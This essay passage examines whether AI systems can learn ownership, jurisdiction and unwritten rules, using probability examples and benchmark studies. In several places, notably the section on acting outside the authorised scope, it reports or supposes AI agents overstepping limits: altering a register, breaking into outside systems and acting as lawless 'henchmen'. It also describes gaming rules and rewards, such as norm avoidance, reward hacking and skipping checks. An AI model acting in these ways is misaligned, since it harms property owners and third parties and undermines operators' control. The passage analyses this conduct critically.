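Suppose a field belongs to one of two families, the Hills or the Marshes, and an observer initially has no reason to favour either. Five signs are visible: whose fence encloses the field, who gets the tax bill, whose name is on the gate, who collects the rent, and whom the neighbours ask before they cross. Each sign points to the true owner nine times in ten, and the signs' errors are independent.

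A sign that points to the Hills is nine times as likely if they own the field as if they do not, so it multiplies the odds in their favour by nine. If all five signs point to the Hills, the odds are 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, a probability of about 0.99998. Any four of them give odds of 6,561 to 1, or about 0.99985, so losing any one sign would barely change the observer's confidence.

Suppose instead that all five signs copy a land register. The tax office takes its addresses from the register, the neighbours look up the name there before they ask permission, and so on. The register names the wrong family once in a hundred cases.

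| Number of signs seen, all pointing to the Hills | Probability that the Hills are the owners, if the signs are independent | The same probability, if all the signs copy the register |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.99985 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.99 |

In the second case the signs always agree, but confidence cannot rise above 0.99, even if the observer finds a hundred more signs of the same kind. Someone who knew that each sign is right 99 times in 100, but wrongly assumed the signs were independent, would calculate odds of 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion to 1, when the true odds are 99 to 1.

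The copying also changes which latent the learner finds. When the signs are independent, the owner satisfies mediation exactly and redundancy approximately. Averaged over all possible patterns of signs, including conflicting ones, one sign leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the owner, four leave 0.08, and five leave 0.04. A single sign is too weak for the strong redundancy the theorem requires, but an observer with fifty signs could group them into two batches of 25 and meet the requirement almost perfectly.

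When the signs copy the register, the name in the register satisfies both conditions exactly, because it determines every sign and can be recovered from any one of them. The rightful owner, meaning the family that holds the field through valid transfers, satisfies neither condition exactly. Even when the rightful owner is known, the signs remain linked, because if one is wrong then all are. The rightful owner also can't be recovered with certainty from any sign, because no sign shows which entries are mistaken. A learner that looks for the variable behind the five signs will therefore find the registered owner, and it will have no evidence from the signs that it has missed anything.

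Suppose Alice is a lawyer who thinks in terms of rightful owners, and Bob is a learner who has only the register entry. They can make identical predictions about tax bills and rent, but the exact theorem does not guarantee that Alice's concept could be recovered from anything in Bob's model. The approximate version is more reassuring, because the entry leaves only about 0.08 bits of doubt about the rightful owner. But that figure is an average over all fields, and families go to court over the one field in a hundred where the registered owner is not the rightful one.

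Fences, tax bills and rent also look the same whether or not the law treats a mistaken entry in the land records as valid, so a learner could not tell from them which rule applied. If it assumed that the recorded owner is always the legal owner, it would be right in England, where a mistaken entry counts until someone corrects it, but wrong about mistaken entries in most American states.

### A variable with no effects of its own

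People who discuss natural abstractions online have worried that an AI could misunderstand what it means to own a house. Rightful ownership depends on how the house passed from one person to the next, but an AI sees mainly the records that exist now. It could learn the relation that people have actually implemented, and conclude that they care about whose name is on record. One participant feared that such an AI might take bizarre actions if asked to optimise something connected with property rights. For example, if its owner told it to make sure that the Hills own the field, it might alter the register. The tax bill, the rent and the neighbours' requests would then go to the Hills, and the AI would have succeeded according to its own concept of ownership.

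Another participant proposed names for two kinds of abstraction. A causal abstraction groups things with similar causes and effects, as temperature does for many different arrangements of molecules. A protocol abstraction is an extra variable that follows made-up rules. Its main purpose is to let people coordinate and to ensure there is a truth of the matter even when somebody deceives the others. Debt is an example, since a borrower who forges a receipt still owes the money even if everyone believes the receipt. The participant called such variables "epiphenomenal", meaning they have no effects of their own.

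Wentworth's work on information at a distance helps explain why the register entry is easier to learn than the rightful owner. In the interview, he describes a result he calls the telephone theorem, which applies to worlds like ours where things directly affect only what is near them. Over a long distance, noise wipes out all information except what is passed along almost perfectly. The energy of an isolated gas lasts because physics conserves it, but no physical law preserves the fact that somebody forged a deed seventy years ago. Records of such facts survive only if people copy and guard them, and people guard the register more carefully than the papers behind it.

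Even so, "epiphenomenal" is too strong a word for title where people check the records. Suppose one of the Marshes finds proof that the Hills' deed was forged, and a court corrects the register. The Marshes then receive the tax bill and the rent. Nobody could have predicted this from the name in the register alone. If a learner followed 10,000 fields with 100 wrong entries, and courts corrected ten of them, it would see ten changes that no sale explained, each following the discovery of an invalid transfer. It could infer that whether an entry is correct depends on something other than the entry itself, and that other mistaken entries probably remain undiscovered, although it could not tell which.

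A learner therefore has some chance of identifying the rightful owner if it can watch people check the register against evidence that was not copied from it. If nobody ever checks, who the rightful owner is makes no difference to anything the learner could observe.

### Why people may choose a cruder line

Even with plenty of independent evidence, a learner could put a boundary in the wrong place because people did not put it where the statistics suggest. An argument for this that has circulated among alignment researchers uses Schelling's idea of focal points. Imagine objects that fall into two natural clusters, each object with forty features that carry a little information about its cluster. A forty-first feature, a yes-or-no mark with no importance in itself, indicates the right cluster three times in four. Two people must make the same decision about each object, but each can look at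 only one feature and they cannot communicate. If both use the mark, they misplace a quarter of the objects but always act alike, whereas if they use different features, their decisions will often clash.

Voting and signing contracts require something like judgement and experience, which people can recognise but find hard to measure or prove to others. Age is easy to check, so a society settles on an age of majority, knowing that some younger people would vote more wisely than some older ones. Where no simple measurement exists, people can let an authority decide. Few American shoppers know the official definition of a grade AA egg, and for most of them it is an egg that the Department of Agriculture has graded AA.

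The rowing club's list of members serves the same purpose. Suppose two stewards hand out boats on alternate days, and each decides for himself who really belongs to the club. If each is right nine times in ten and their mistakes are independent, they agree about only 82 people in every 100, since both are right about 81 and both wrong about one. The other 18 get a boat on some days and not on others. If both stewards use the list, they agree about everybody, even if it matches their idea of who belongs in only 75 cases out of 100.

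A learner that grouped people by how they behave would probably use attendance. The resulting groups might describe the club's life better than the membership list does, but they would be wrong about who may vote at the general meeting.

Wentworth does not expect natural abstractions to have sharp edges. In the interview, he says a whale is at the edge of the fish cluster and also belongs with the mammals. On his view, one can say precisely how fish typically vary without drawing a line between fish and everything else. That is enough for most talk about fish, but disputes over title or jurisdiction are usually about the line itself. A court asked whether the Hills own a field cannot answer that it is a borderline case.

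A public test is easier to learn than the quality it stands in for because it creates sharp differences in how similar people are treated. Polling officials turn away someone a day short of eighteen and give a ballot to someone a day older, although the two are alike in almost every other way. Gradual differences in maturity could not produce such a sudden change in treatment. A learner that compared cases close to the line, rather than typical ones, could discover that the rule concerns age and find the exact threshold. It could discover the club's list in the same way, by noticing that two equally keen rowers are treated differently at the general meeting.

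However, a public test gives people a reason to pass it without having the quality it was meant to indicate. For example, firms can hand out job titles at little cost, and finance now has many vice presidents. Similarly, Nottebohm, who bought Liechtenstein nationality, met the state's legal test with almost no connection to the country. A learner that had found the test and the quality going together in the past would make mistakes once people started passing the test without having the quality.

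### Three things to learn about ownership

The question of whether an AI could learn ownership from observation combines three questions that need different evidence: what ownership entails (the status rule), what confers it in a particular place (the base rule), and who owns a particular thing.

| What the learner wants to know | Example | Where the evidence lies | Would different learners converge? |
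|---|---|---|---|
| What ownership entails | An owner may keep strangers off and may sell | Many owners in many societies | Probably, on the core |
| What confers ownership here | Whether an honest buyer of stolen goods becomes the owner | Disputes under one legal system | Only if they know which system each case falls under |
| Who owns this thing | Whether the field is the Hills' or the Marshes' | One field's history and records | Only on what the records show, unless they can check the history |

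*The Concepts* gives a physical example that parallels the difference between the status rule and the base rule. Two pistons filled with gas push against each other until they balance. The gases then have the same pressure, although one may be hotter and less dense than the other. Pressure is a natural latent across both pistons, while temperature is a natural latent across the regions inside each piston, and measuring one piston doesn't reveal the temperature of the other.

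The core of what ownership entails resembles the pressure in that separate samples would give the same result. Large batches of cases from England and from Italy would both show one person deciding how a thing is used, keeping others away from it and being able to pass it on. People in most societies have to settle who uses what, so a learner that had studied one country would know roughly what owners in another could do, once it could identify them. According to the compilation, Critch suggests that the abstract principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to carry over between species. That is most plausible for a principle as general as asking before using what somebody else controls. The details vary, however. In Sweden and Scotland the public may walk across most open land, so a learner from elsewhere would overestimate what owners there can forbid.

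What makes someone an owner resembles temperature in that two large random batches of sales from the same country should lead to the same conclusions about its law. But most sales would reveal no difference between English and Italian law, because under both an honest buyer who pays an owner becomes the owner. The two laws produce different results in rare cases, such as the theft of Winkworth's carvings. If one sale in 10,000 led to a dispute over stolen goods, a batch of 10,000 sales would have about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such dispute, and a batch of 50,000 would have a better than 99 per cent chance.

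The learner would also need to know which law governed each dispute. If English and Italian cases were mixed together without labels, the original owner would win some and lose others for no visible reason. Labelling each case with the country where it was heard would not be enough, because Winkworth sued in London but the judge applied Italian law to the sale. A learner might work out that the place of sale matters, but only from cross-border disputes, which are even rarer.

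A legislature can also change a base rule in a day. Someone who had watched generations of sales at Bermondsey Market would have had excellent evidence that honest buyers there got good title to stolen goods. After Parliament abolished that rule, the same evidence supported a false conclusion. Physical abstractions do not usually fail like this, because no one can change the relation between a gas's pressure and temperature.

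Ownership of a particular field is different again, because there is only one such field, with one history. A learner has little data to work with, like someone who has seen three tosses of a bent coin rather than a thousand. It could know everything about ownership in general and still not know whether this field belongs to the Hills or the Marshes, just as someone could understand marriage perfectly without knowing who is married to whom. It has to look up the answer or trace the transfers. Different learners who consult the same record will agree on what it contains.

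According to Wentworth, one symptom of a word with no natural abstraction behind it is that people who use it keep confusing one another because nobody has quite the same concept. "Owner" does well by this test. An English lawyer and an Italian lawyer can agree on what it would mean to own a stolen carving and still disagree about who owns it, because they share the concept but draw its boundary in different places.

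### Does the observer choose the abstraction?

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis object that a good summary of the world depends on who is using it. Pressure, for example, is useful to creatures that cannot follow single molecules. A creature with other senses, or one that cared only about the path of a single molecule, might divide up the same gas differently. The critics add that current AI systems learn mostly from photographs and texts that people have made, at the scale and with the instruments that suit people. If these systems form similar concepts, it may be because they share a source rather than because they have all found the same structure in nature.

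The usual reply is that observers have less choice than this suggests. Any real instrument has limited precision, and small errors grow. In the interview Wentworth uses the example of billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty, so an error of a nanometre becomes an error of a centimetre after about 23 collisions. Errors grow in the same way in a gas, so even an observer interested only in one molecule could soon do no better than to know the temperature and pressure. Observers can also build new instruments, such as thermal cameras for detecting infrared light, so their original senses matter less over time. Wentworth and Lorell add that natural latents should suit many kinds of learner. A learner with limited memory benefits from the smallest summary that contains everything the parts have in common, and one with unreliable inputs benefits from a summary it can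 recover from several places.

This reply is strong for gases but weaker for fields. Chaos eliminates nearly all the ways of summarising a gas, but nothing comparable eliminates the thousands of possible rules for assigning land. Those alternatives disappear only because people in a particular place expect one another to follow one rule. A learner therefore has to observe what those people say, record and enforce, and better instruments for examining the soil and the hedge would not help.

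A conventional boundary depends on the people who take part in the convention, but it need not depend on the learner. An AI and a foreign anthropologist could have completely different senses and purposes and still agree that a group of villagers gives a field to whoever occupied it first, because this is a fact about the villagers that either learner could get wrong. In principle, different learners can converge on the same boundary, provided they have access to the same community's practice.

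The critics' point about shared sources still affects how much weight agreement among AI systems deserves. If five systems trained on much the same text all report that the field belongs to the Hills, and that text drew on the register, their agreement has the same weakness as the agreement between the fence, the tax bill and the rent. A sixth such system would add no evidence, but one that had examined the original deeds might.

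## How well do current AI systems pick up unwritten rules and legal categories?

Many boundaries are not recorded in any deed or register. A newcomer to a village learns which path is private by watching who uses it and whom the neighbours scold. Researchers have recently built simulated communities to test whether AI systems can learn in the same way.

Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) studied artificial agents that learned by trial and error as they gathered berries. One kind of berry made the agents ill some time later, and they could punish one another for eating it. In some runs a harmless berry was also taboo, which the researchers call a silly rule. Agents in those runs learned to enforce and obey the useful rule faster, apparently because the silly one gave them more practice at punishing. In a study by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues (2023), each agent saw all the punishments in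 its group and learned from them which behaviour was approved and which was disapproved. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punished. These groups developed shared rules although nobody had programmed any particular rule.

Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan (2024) also used ordinary obedience as evidence. Their agents assume that most people follow some common set of rules, and use Bayesian inference to infer those rules from what people do. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that villagers are forbidden to cross a certain meadow, and that 95 per cent of them would walk round it if crossing were forbidden but only 20 per cent if it were allowed. Each villager seen walking round then multiplies the odds of a prohibition by 4.75. Five in a row raise the odds from 99 to 1 against to about 24 to 1 in favour, even though the newcomer has never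 seen anyone cross the meadow or be punished for crossing it.

### A café with a hidden rule

Large language models know many real customs from their training text, so testing whether they can learn a new one requires rules they can't have read about. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented, arbitrary rules. A model controls a newcomer in a grid-based café shared by six to ten characters. The newcomer has an errand, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Nothing physically stops it from breaking the hidden rule, but any character who does loses points and is marked with a red X for one step.

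The rules come in four families:

- **Access** (12 rules) limits where anyone may go. For example, nobody may leave through the left door.
- **Procedure** (11 rules) limits how or when a character may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** (16 rules) sets the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag that starts to the right.
- **Allocation** (11 rules) settles who may use a shared thing. For example, characters in orange shirts sit in the top left of the room and those in green shirts in the bottom left.

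The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. The model writes down its guess at the rule with a confidence score, and can revise it at each step. One of the other characters ignores the rule, so the newcomer can see violations punished. After the last step, the researchers freeze the guess and run six tests, three in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. They design each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes the errand without any violation, which Li and colleagues call joint success.

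| Percentage of tests with joint success | Access rules, café | Allocation rules, café | All rules, café | All rules, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| People (best result for each of 25 rules) | 100 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

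Four smaller open-weight models almost never succeeded. The errands themselves are easy for the strongest models, and Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the rule.

Fifty people tried two rules each, giving about four attempts per rule, and the human score in the table counts only the best attempt at each. This is enough to show that a person can learn the rules, as Li and colleagues intended, but not that a typical person would beat Opus 5.

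Access rules resemble the territorial side of jurisdiction, because the same act is harmless on one side of a line and penalised on the other, whoever does it. Allocation rules are the closest in the set to title and membership, because what a character may do depends on who it is or on what others already occupy. In seven of the eleven allocation rules, the colour of the character's shirt matters. All three leading models did worse on allocation than on access, and so did the people tested. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one allocation test in seven even after being told the rule, so these rules are also harder to apply.

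Comparisons between models within a family are shaky. The café allocation score comes from 33 tests based on only 11 final guesses. Opus 5 passed 10 of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 16. The models also differed in how well they applied an access rule after a change of building. Opus 5 again scored 69.4 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 44.4 per cent.

The café has no equivalent of the field's absent owner. A shirt is visible, but a member of the rowing club looks the same as a regular guest. Characters also cannot sell seats to each other, so solving all 50 rules would not show that a model could follow a chain of title.

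### Learning only from one's own mistakes

The models' guesses about the rule improved mostly in the first 50 steps and hardly at all afterward, although the models kept breaking the rule and being penalized. Li and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each guess matched the true rule. Guesses improved most right after a model broke the rule itself, less after someone else broke it, and hardly at all after the model had watched others obey. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

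In one run GPT-5.6 Sol decided that characters must stay more than six squares away from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps other characters broke this supposed rule 173 times and nobody received an X, but the model kept its guess until it was itself penalised for a move. Every violation in this café brings an immediate X, so a single unpunished move would have refuted the guess for anyone who knew that. Even if only one violation in ten were punished, the chance of 173 going unpunished would be about 1 in 80 million.

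The way the evidence was presented may explain part of the failure. The model's memory held the last ten steps plus up to five earlier ones that involved a penalty, so it kept the penalties but lost most examples of obedience. The text prompt also stated when the model itself had received an X, but the model had to spot other characters' Xs in the picture. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 173 moves came at about three per step, so ten steps typically included about thirty of them.

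This weakness matters a great deal for property, because most people keep off other people's land most of the time, and the main evidence of a boundary is that people don't cross it. An AI that learned mainly from its own penalties would have to trespass to find out where it may not go. It would also never learn that a field is off limits if the owner never catches anybody.

To check whether successful models were just copying their neighbours, Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the rules but did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. In one of the runs with those two rules, it mistook the pauses for a custom about queueing and right of way. Anyone inferring a rule from behaviour faces this risk, because communities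 have many habits that outsiders can ignore without being punished.

Training helped a little. The researchers took a small model that had never succeeded, trained it on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. The best method taught the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether others' actions were violations, and raised joint success to 13.7 per cent. Even then, the model learned almost nothing from what other characters did. Larger models might respond better to such training, but the experiment did not include any.

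The café is also a much easier place to learn than a village. Its rule stays the same throughout, every violation brings an immediate public penalty, and the other characters follow a script. In real life, a trespasser may hear from the owner's lawyer months later or never, and the neighbours may disagree about whether he did anything wrong. The naming games showed that populations of language models can form conventions, but each agent only had to match a partner, whereas the newcomer in the café has to discover an existing rule.

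### Intuitions about who owns what

People have views about ownership that they did not get from a statute, and language models could have picked these up from their training text. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the judgments of people and models, using 42 short stories in which two to four people have some claim to the same thing. The researchers asked 108 people in China and 24 versions of language models to divide 100 points among the claimants. Both groups were told to judge from the facts given and not from legal precedent.

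The average similarity between a model's answers and a person's was 0.698, where 1 means identical answers. This is almost the same as the 0.700 between two people, but the similarity between two models was 0.829, so the models' answers varied much less than people's. The models were also more likely to split a thing between its claimants. In one story, one partner bought a tent and both used it. Some participants gave the buyer all 100 points and others gave about half, while the models gave the buyer about 70, a compromise that neither group of participants had chosen.

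In another story, one person uncovers a piece of amber, but a wave carries it off before she can pick it up, and a second person later finds and takes it. The participants broadly agreed that the amber belonged entirely to the second person, although Hume thought nobody could settle a rather similar question, whether a spear stuck in a city gate counted as taking possession of the city. The models did not give the participants' answer. One group of models gave the second person 70 points and the other gave only 40.

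The most revealing difference between models and people is how they respond to public recognition. Xiao and colleagues compared stories in which the community did or did not acknowledge a later holder as the owner. When it did, the models gave that holder about 16 points more, while people gave about 4 fewer. The stories differed in other ways too, so recognition may not explain the whole gap. If it does, the models would be easy to fool in a case like that of Barry Smith's murderer, whose neighbours all took him for the owner of the house.

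The study measures intuitions, which a court may not follow. English and Italian judges would reach different decisions about a stolen carving whatever the public thought, and neither would award someone a 70 per cent share of it. The study also took place in one country, so it doesn't show whether the models' intuitions are closer to those of people elsewhere.

### Whose law does a model apply?

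Written law is in some ways easier for a language model to learn than unwritten custom, because its training data includes statutes and judgments. But these come from many countries. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested what models do when the user doesn't say which country they mean. They wrote 60 short prompts, each in English and Chinese, on topics such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination, and removed everything that pointed to a particular country. They gave the prompts to four American and three Chinese models under three sets of instructions, and a bilingual reader labelled all 2,520 answers.

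The language of the question largely determined which country's law the models assumed. When told to give one direct answer, they relied on American rules in 74.5 per cent of answers to English prompts and on Chinese rules in 53.3 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed this tendency, wherever their developers were based. Without that instruction, many answers to English prompts compared several countries or kept to general principles, but the American models still assumed Chinese law in 42.9 per cent of their answers to Chinese prompts.

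The prompts were bare phrases, whereas real users often mention where they live. But a Chinese student in Germany who asks in her own language about her rights as a tenant could easily get a fluent answer about the wrong country's law. A user's language is a bad guide to which legal system applies, and so is where the user lives, as Winkworth's case showed.

Naming the place removes this problem, but the model may still get the law there wrong. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) posed the same 100 everyday legal problems as if they had arisen in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three leading models of late 2024 to name and summarise a law that applied, and two lawyers looked up each law to check. How often a model made things up depended significantly on the city. Asked what happens in Sydney when a defendant flees before trial, one model cited a real section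 of a statute, but that section deals with offenders whose parole or similar order has been revoked. The models answered each question ten times, and answers repeated in the same words were more likely to be right, so varying answers give users some warning of an error. Current models are much stronger, so the study's error rates are out of date.

The most direct test of whether models keep legal systems apart is *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It contains 385 sets of facts that don't mention a country, each with the legal results under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law the contract may depend on the guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and German law may require a legal representative to consent before or after the purchase. In some questions, the model must give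 the result under one named legal system. In others, it must choose the correct one of several complete sets of three results. In the hardest, it must assign a result to each legal system from a pool of possible results.

| Percentage correct | One named system | Choosing the right set of three | Assigning a result to each system, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
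| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise plausible legal results without reliably connecting each one to the right country. The multiple-choice sets may hide this weakness, since a model can reject a whole set after detecting one mistake.

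The way the questions were selected gives reason to doubt both the high and the low scores in the table. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro independently gave the same answer and cited suitable authorities. Lawyers then reviewed the remaining questions. This filter removes questions that are hard for current models, so the near-perfect scores in the first two columns probably overstate the models' knowledge of the law. It also makes the last column hard to explain, because GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got fewer than half right, although they are successors to two of the three models that had agreed on those answers.

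GPT-5.6's errors are also odd. It assigned the right result to China in 47.6 per cent of cases, to California in 46.6 and to Germany in 50.7, and it got all three right in 43.7. If these figures cover the same questions, it must have got all three wrong in at least two fifths of them. A model that only confused German law with Chinese law would still have got California right. Getting all three wrong looks more like misunderstanding the task or the required form of answer. Llama's errors fit the paper's explanation better, since it was right about California far more often than about China. Opus 4.8's score shows that a current model can do the task most of the time.

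All the models were much worse at citing authorities than at giving results. Even on questions about one named system, no model in the table scored above 68 out of 100 for its citations. A correct answer that cites the wrong statute is of limited use to someone who has to persuade a court.

Laws also change over time, so a question about title may need a date as well as a country. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests models on Thai law as it stood on particular dates. A model's score fell by about 0.25 points on a ten-point scale when it read the current version of a law that the legislature had amended since the events, and by about 0.8 points when it lacked a repealed law. Giving a model any legal text to read raised its score by 0.8 to 2.4 points, so for these models access to the law mattered more than having exactly the right version. These figures are averages over many questions, and the wrong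 version can reverse the answer to a single one. If someone bought a stolen painting at Bermondsey Market before Parliament abolished the market rule, a model applying today's law would wrongly conclude that the buyer had no title to it.

### The missing test of title and nationality

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to test systematically whether a model can tell who owns a thing, or who is a national, under one legal system rather than another. The questions by Yang and colleagues cover contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, but not property or nationality, for which there is only fragmentary evidence.

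*LEGO* (2026), which presents a system for legal reasoning, includes a question of Chinese law that comes close to the problem of the mistaken land register. The holder of a mortgage over a house transfers it to a bank, the land registry records the bank as the new holder, and the bank lends money in reliance on the register. Every rival system in the comparison, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, answered that the transfer was lawful because registration had completed it. They overlooked a more specific rule that a mortgage cannot be separated from the debt it secures. As the learner in the example of the Hills and the Marshes would, they treated the entry in the register as final. But this is a single question, and the researchers picked it because all the rival systems failed it.

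*PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of practical legal work, contains a worked example with the same structure as Winkworth's case, about whether two properties belong to one spouse or both. The reference answer cites China's statute on cases with a foreign element, applies the civil code of Macau, and finds that one property belongs to both spouses and the other to only one of them. A benchmark with several hundred such questions, covering many countries, would show whether models can choose the right legal system and then apply its rules of title.

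The nearest work on nationality starts from people whose nationality is already known. *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (2026) describes a question-answering system that searches legal texts before answering. Plain searching was known to fail for some groups, so the designers wrote the exceptions into the system's instructions. For example, citizens of the European Union have a right of free movement, and for Algerians a 1968 agreement takes precedence over the general immigration code. These exceptions are status rules in Hindriks and Guala's terms. The harder question in Nottebohm's case, whether a person has a nationality that another state must recognise, remains untested.

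### Acting outside the authorised scope

During 2026 AI developers disclosed several incidents in which their agents had acted outside the scope their operators had authorised, in some cases by breaking into the computers of outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Authorisation is a conventional boundary. A contracted security tester and a criminal hacker may type the same commands, and only the owner's permission separates them. An agent that goes too far may have misjudged the limit of its permission, or it may have judged it correctly and gone on regardless. Even when given the rule in the café, GPT-5.6 Sol broke it in about one test in eleven while completing nearly every errand, although a violation lost twice as many points as reaching a goal earned. Some of those violations may have been clumsiness. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis (Alcaraz,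 2026), describes a different danger called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game a rule instead of following it. Better knowledge of boundaries would not prevent this, because an agent that knows exactly where a rule stops applying can get round it more easily.

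## Should an AI be told the boundaries, infer them or defer to a legal system?

Suppose a London warehouse uses an AI agent to release goods and book lorries. Bruno, a dealer from Turin, asks the agent to send him a restored printing press, worth about £100,000, that he stored there last month. A trade association's register, which lists such presses by serial number, names Amir as the owner, but Amir sold the press three years ago to Clare, a printer in Leeds, and nobody updated the entry. Last year thieves took the press from Clare's workshop and sold it in Italy to Bruno, who says he knew nothing about the theft. Clare has just learned where the press is and has written to the warehouse to claim it.

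The register points to Amir as the owner, possession to Bruno, and the history of sales to Clare, unless the Italian sale made Bruno the owner. What the agent does next depends on whether its designers gave it a written rule about ownership, let it learn from how warehouses operate, or made it defer to a body of law.

### A written rule

The simplest rule is to release goods only at the request of the registered owner. Anyone can read it, and an auditor can check every release against the register. An agent that is told the rule also doesn't have to discover it, which was most of GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty in the simulated café.

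In this case the agent would refuse Bruno and Clare and hand the press to Amir, the only one of the three who certainly does not own it. The designers could add exceptions for outdated entries and stolen goods, but the agent would then need to recognise which entries were outdated and determine whether a later sale of stolen goods had given the buyer good title.

H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. In his example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought better drafting could not remove this uncertainty, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want until a case comes up. They wanted a quiet park, but had not considered how much quiet they would give up for toy cars. Similarly, whoever wrote the warehouse's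 rule probably never decided how much delay to accept to protect victims of theft.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, find the same problem in reward functions, the formulas that score an AI's behaviour during training, which they compare to contracts. An ideal contract would set the agent's pay for every action in every possible state of the world, but people cannot foresee all those states, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Reward functions have similar gaps. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

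Adding rewards can make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example, from economics, of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who neglects whatever the tests do not measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Suppose the warehouse's agent earns one point per release and could make twice as many releases if it never checked who owned the goods. Without checks, one release in a hundred goes to the wrong person. The warehouse discovers one in five of these mistakes and deducts 20 points for each one it finds. The expected deduction is only 0.04 points per release, so the agent scores far higher by never checking. The deduction would have to exceed 250 points before checking became the better choice, and the designers could calculate that figure only if they already knew how often mistakes happen and how many go unnoticed.

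Economists sometimes solve this problem by selling the firm to the agent. For an AI, this would mean rewarding it for the warehouse's overall profit, after any losses from lawsuits and departing customers. The AI would then take care over Clare's claim, but only as far as she could cost the warehouse money.

Human workers manage with incomplete contracts because other people's expectations cover what the contracts leave out. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in the way, even if the contract pays only for boxes, because she expects that if she broke it she would have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such an unwritten obligation an implied term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. They consider writing those norms in beforehand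 as impossible as writing a complete contract. Whether breaking the vase is acceptable might depend on whether the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, or on whether the vase is sacred. An agent would therefore need some way to consult the community's norms when the case came up.

### Learning from practice

One way to learn a community's norms is to watch what its members do. Li and colleagues introduce their café experiments with the example of a care home, where a new employee must learn where to walk without disturbing the residents and when people may change the television channel. The home has no manual for this, so she learns by noticing whom people correct.

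An agent that had studied 10,000 warehouse releases would send the press to Bruno. It would have learned that warehouses return goods to whoever deposited them and hardly ever look at a trade register. It would also have learned local habits, such as which regular customers may send a driver without papers.

In most cases that would be right. English law generally lets an honest warehouse return goods to the person who deposited them, even if he turns out not to own them, provided it does not know of a better claim. Clare's letter removes that protection, and if the press is hers, the warehouse could owe her its full value. But perhaps two or three of the 10,000 releases involved such a letter, and most of those disputes probably ended in private settlements, so the agent would have learned the usual practice very well but have almost no evidence about the exception.

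Observed practice can also be unlawful. Many American house deeds once barred sales to Black buyers. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court held that courts could not enforce these clauses, yet many estate agents, lenders and neighbours kept following them for years. An AI that learned from 1950s house sales who could buy on a particular street would have learned the racial boundary, but not that courts had stopped enforcing it.

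This problem grows as agents take over the work. If agents handle nine releases in ten, later agents will learn mostly from the behaviour of earlier ones. An early mistake could then become a custom that no person chose.

### Following the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose building agents that obey the law even when the people they work for want them to break it. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when breaking it would do the user too much harm. A henchman working for Bruno might ship the press tonight if it expected Clare to lose track of the press. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the law of agency, under which an employee must obey the law whatever his employer tells him. Without that duty, employers could profit from harms their staff inflicted on others.

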